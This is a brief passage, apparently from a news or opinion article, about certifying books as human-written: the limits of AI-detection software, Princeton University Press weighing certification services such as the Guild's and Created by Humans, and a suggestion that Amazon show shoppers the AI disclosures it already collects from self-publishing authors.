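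Checking is harder still, because detection software can miss the work of fine-tuned models, and dishonest authors have as much reason to want the mark as honest ones. Princeton University Press is considering several certification services, including the Guild's and one from Created by Humans, but Slashdot quoted the press's chief executive, Christie Henry, as worrying more about the time spent on policing than about authors who secretly use AI.

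Amazon could start by showing shoppers the AI disclosures it already collects from self-publishing authors. Some authors would lie, and a label might not deter many readers, but readers who want books written by people would have some information to help them choose.
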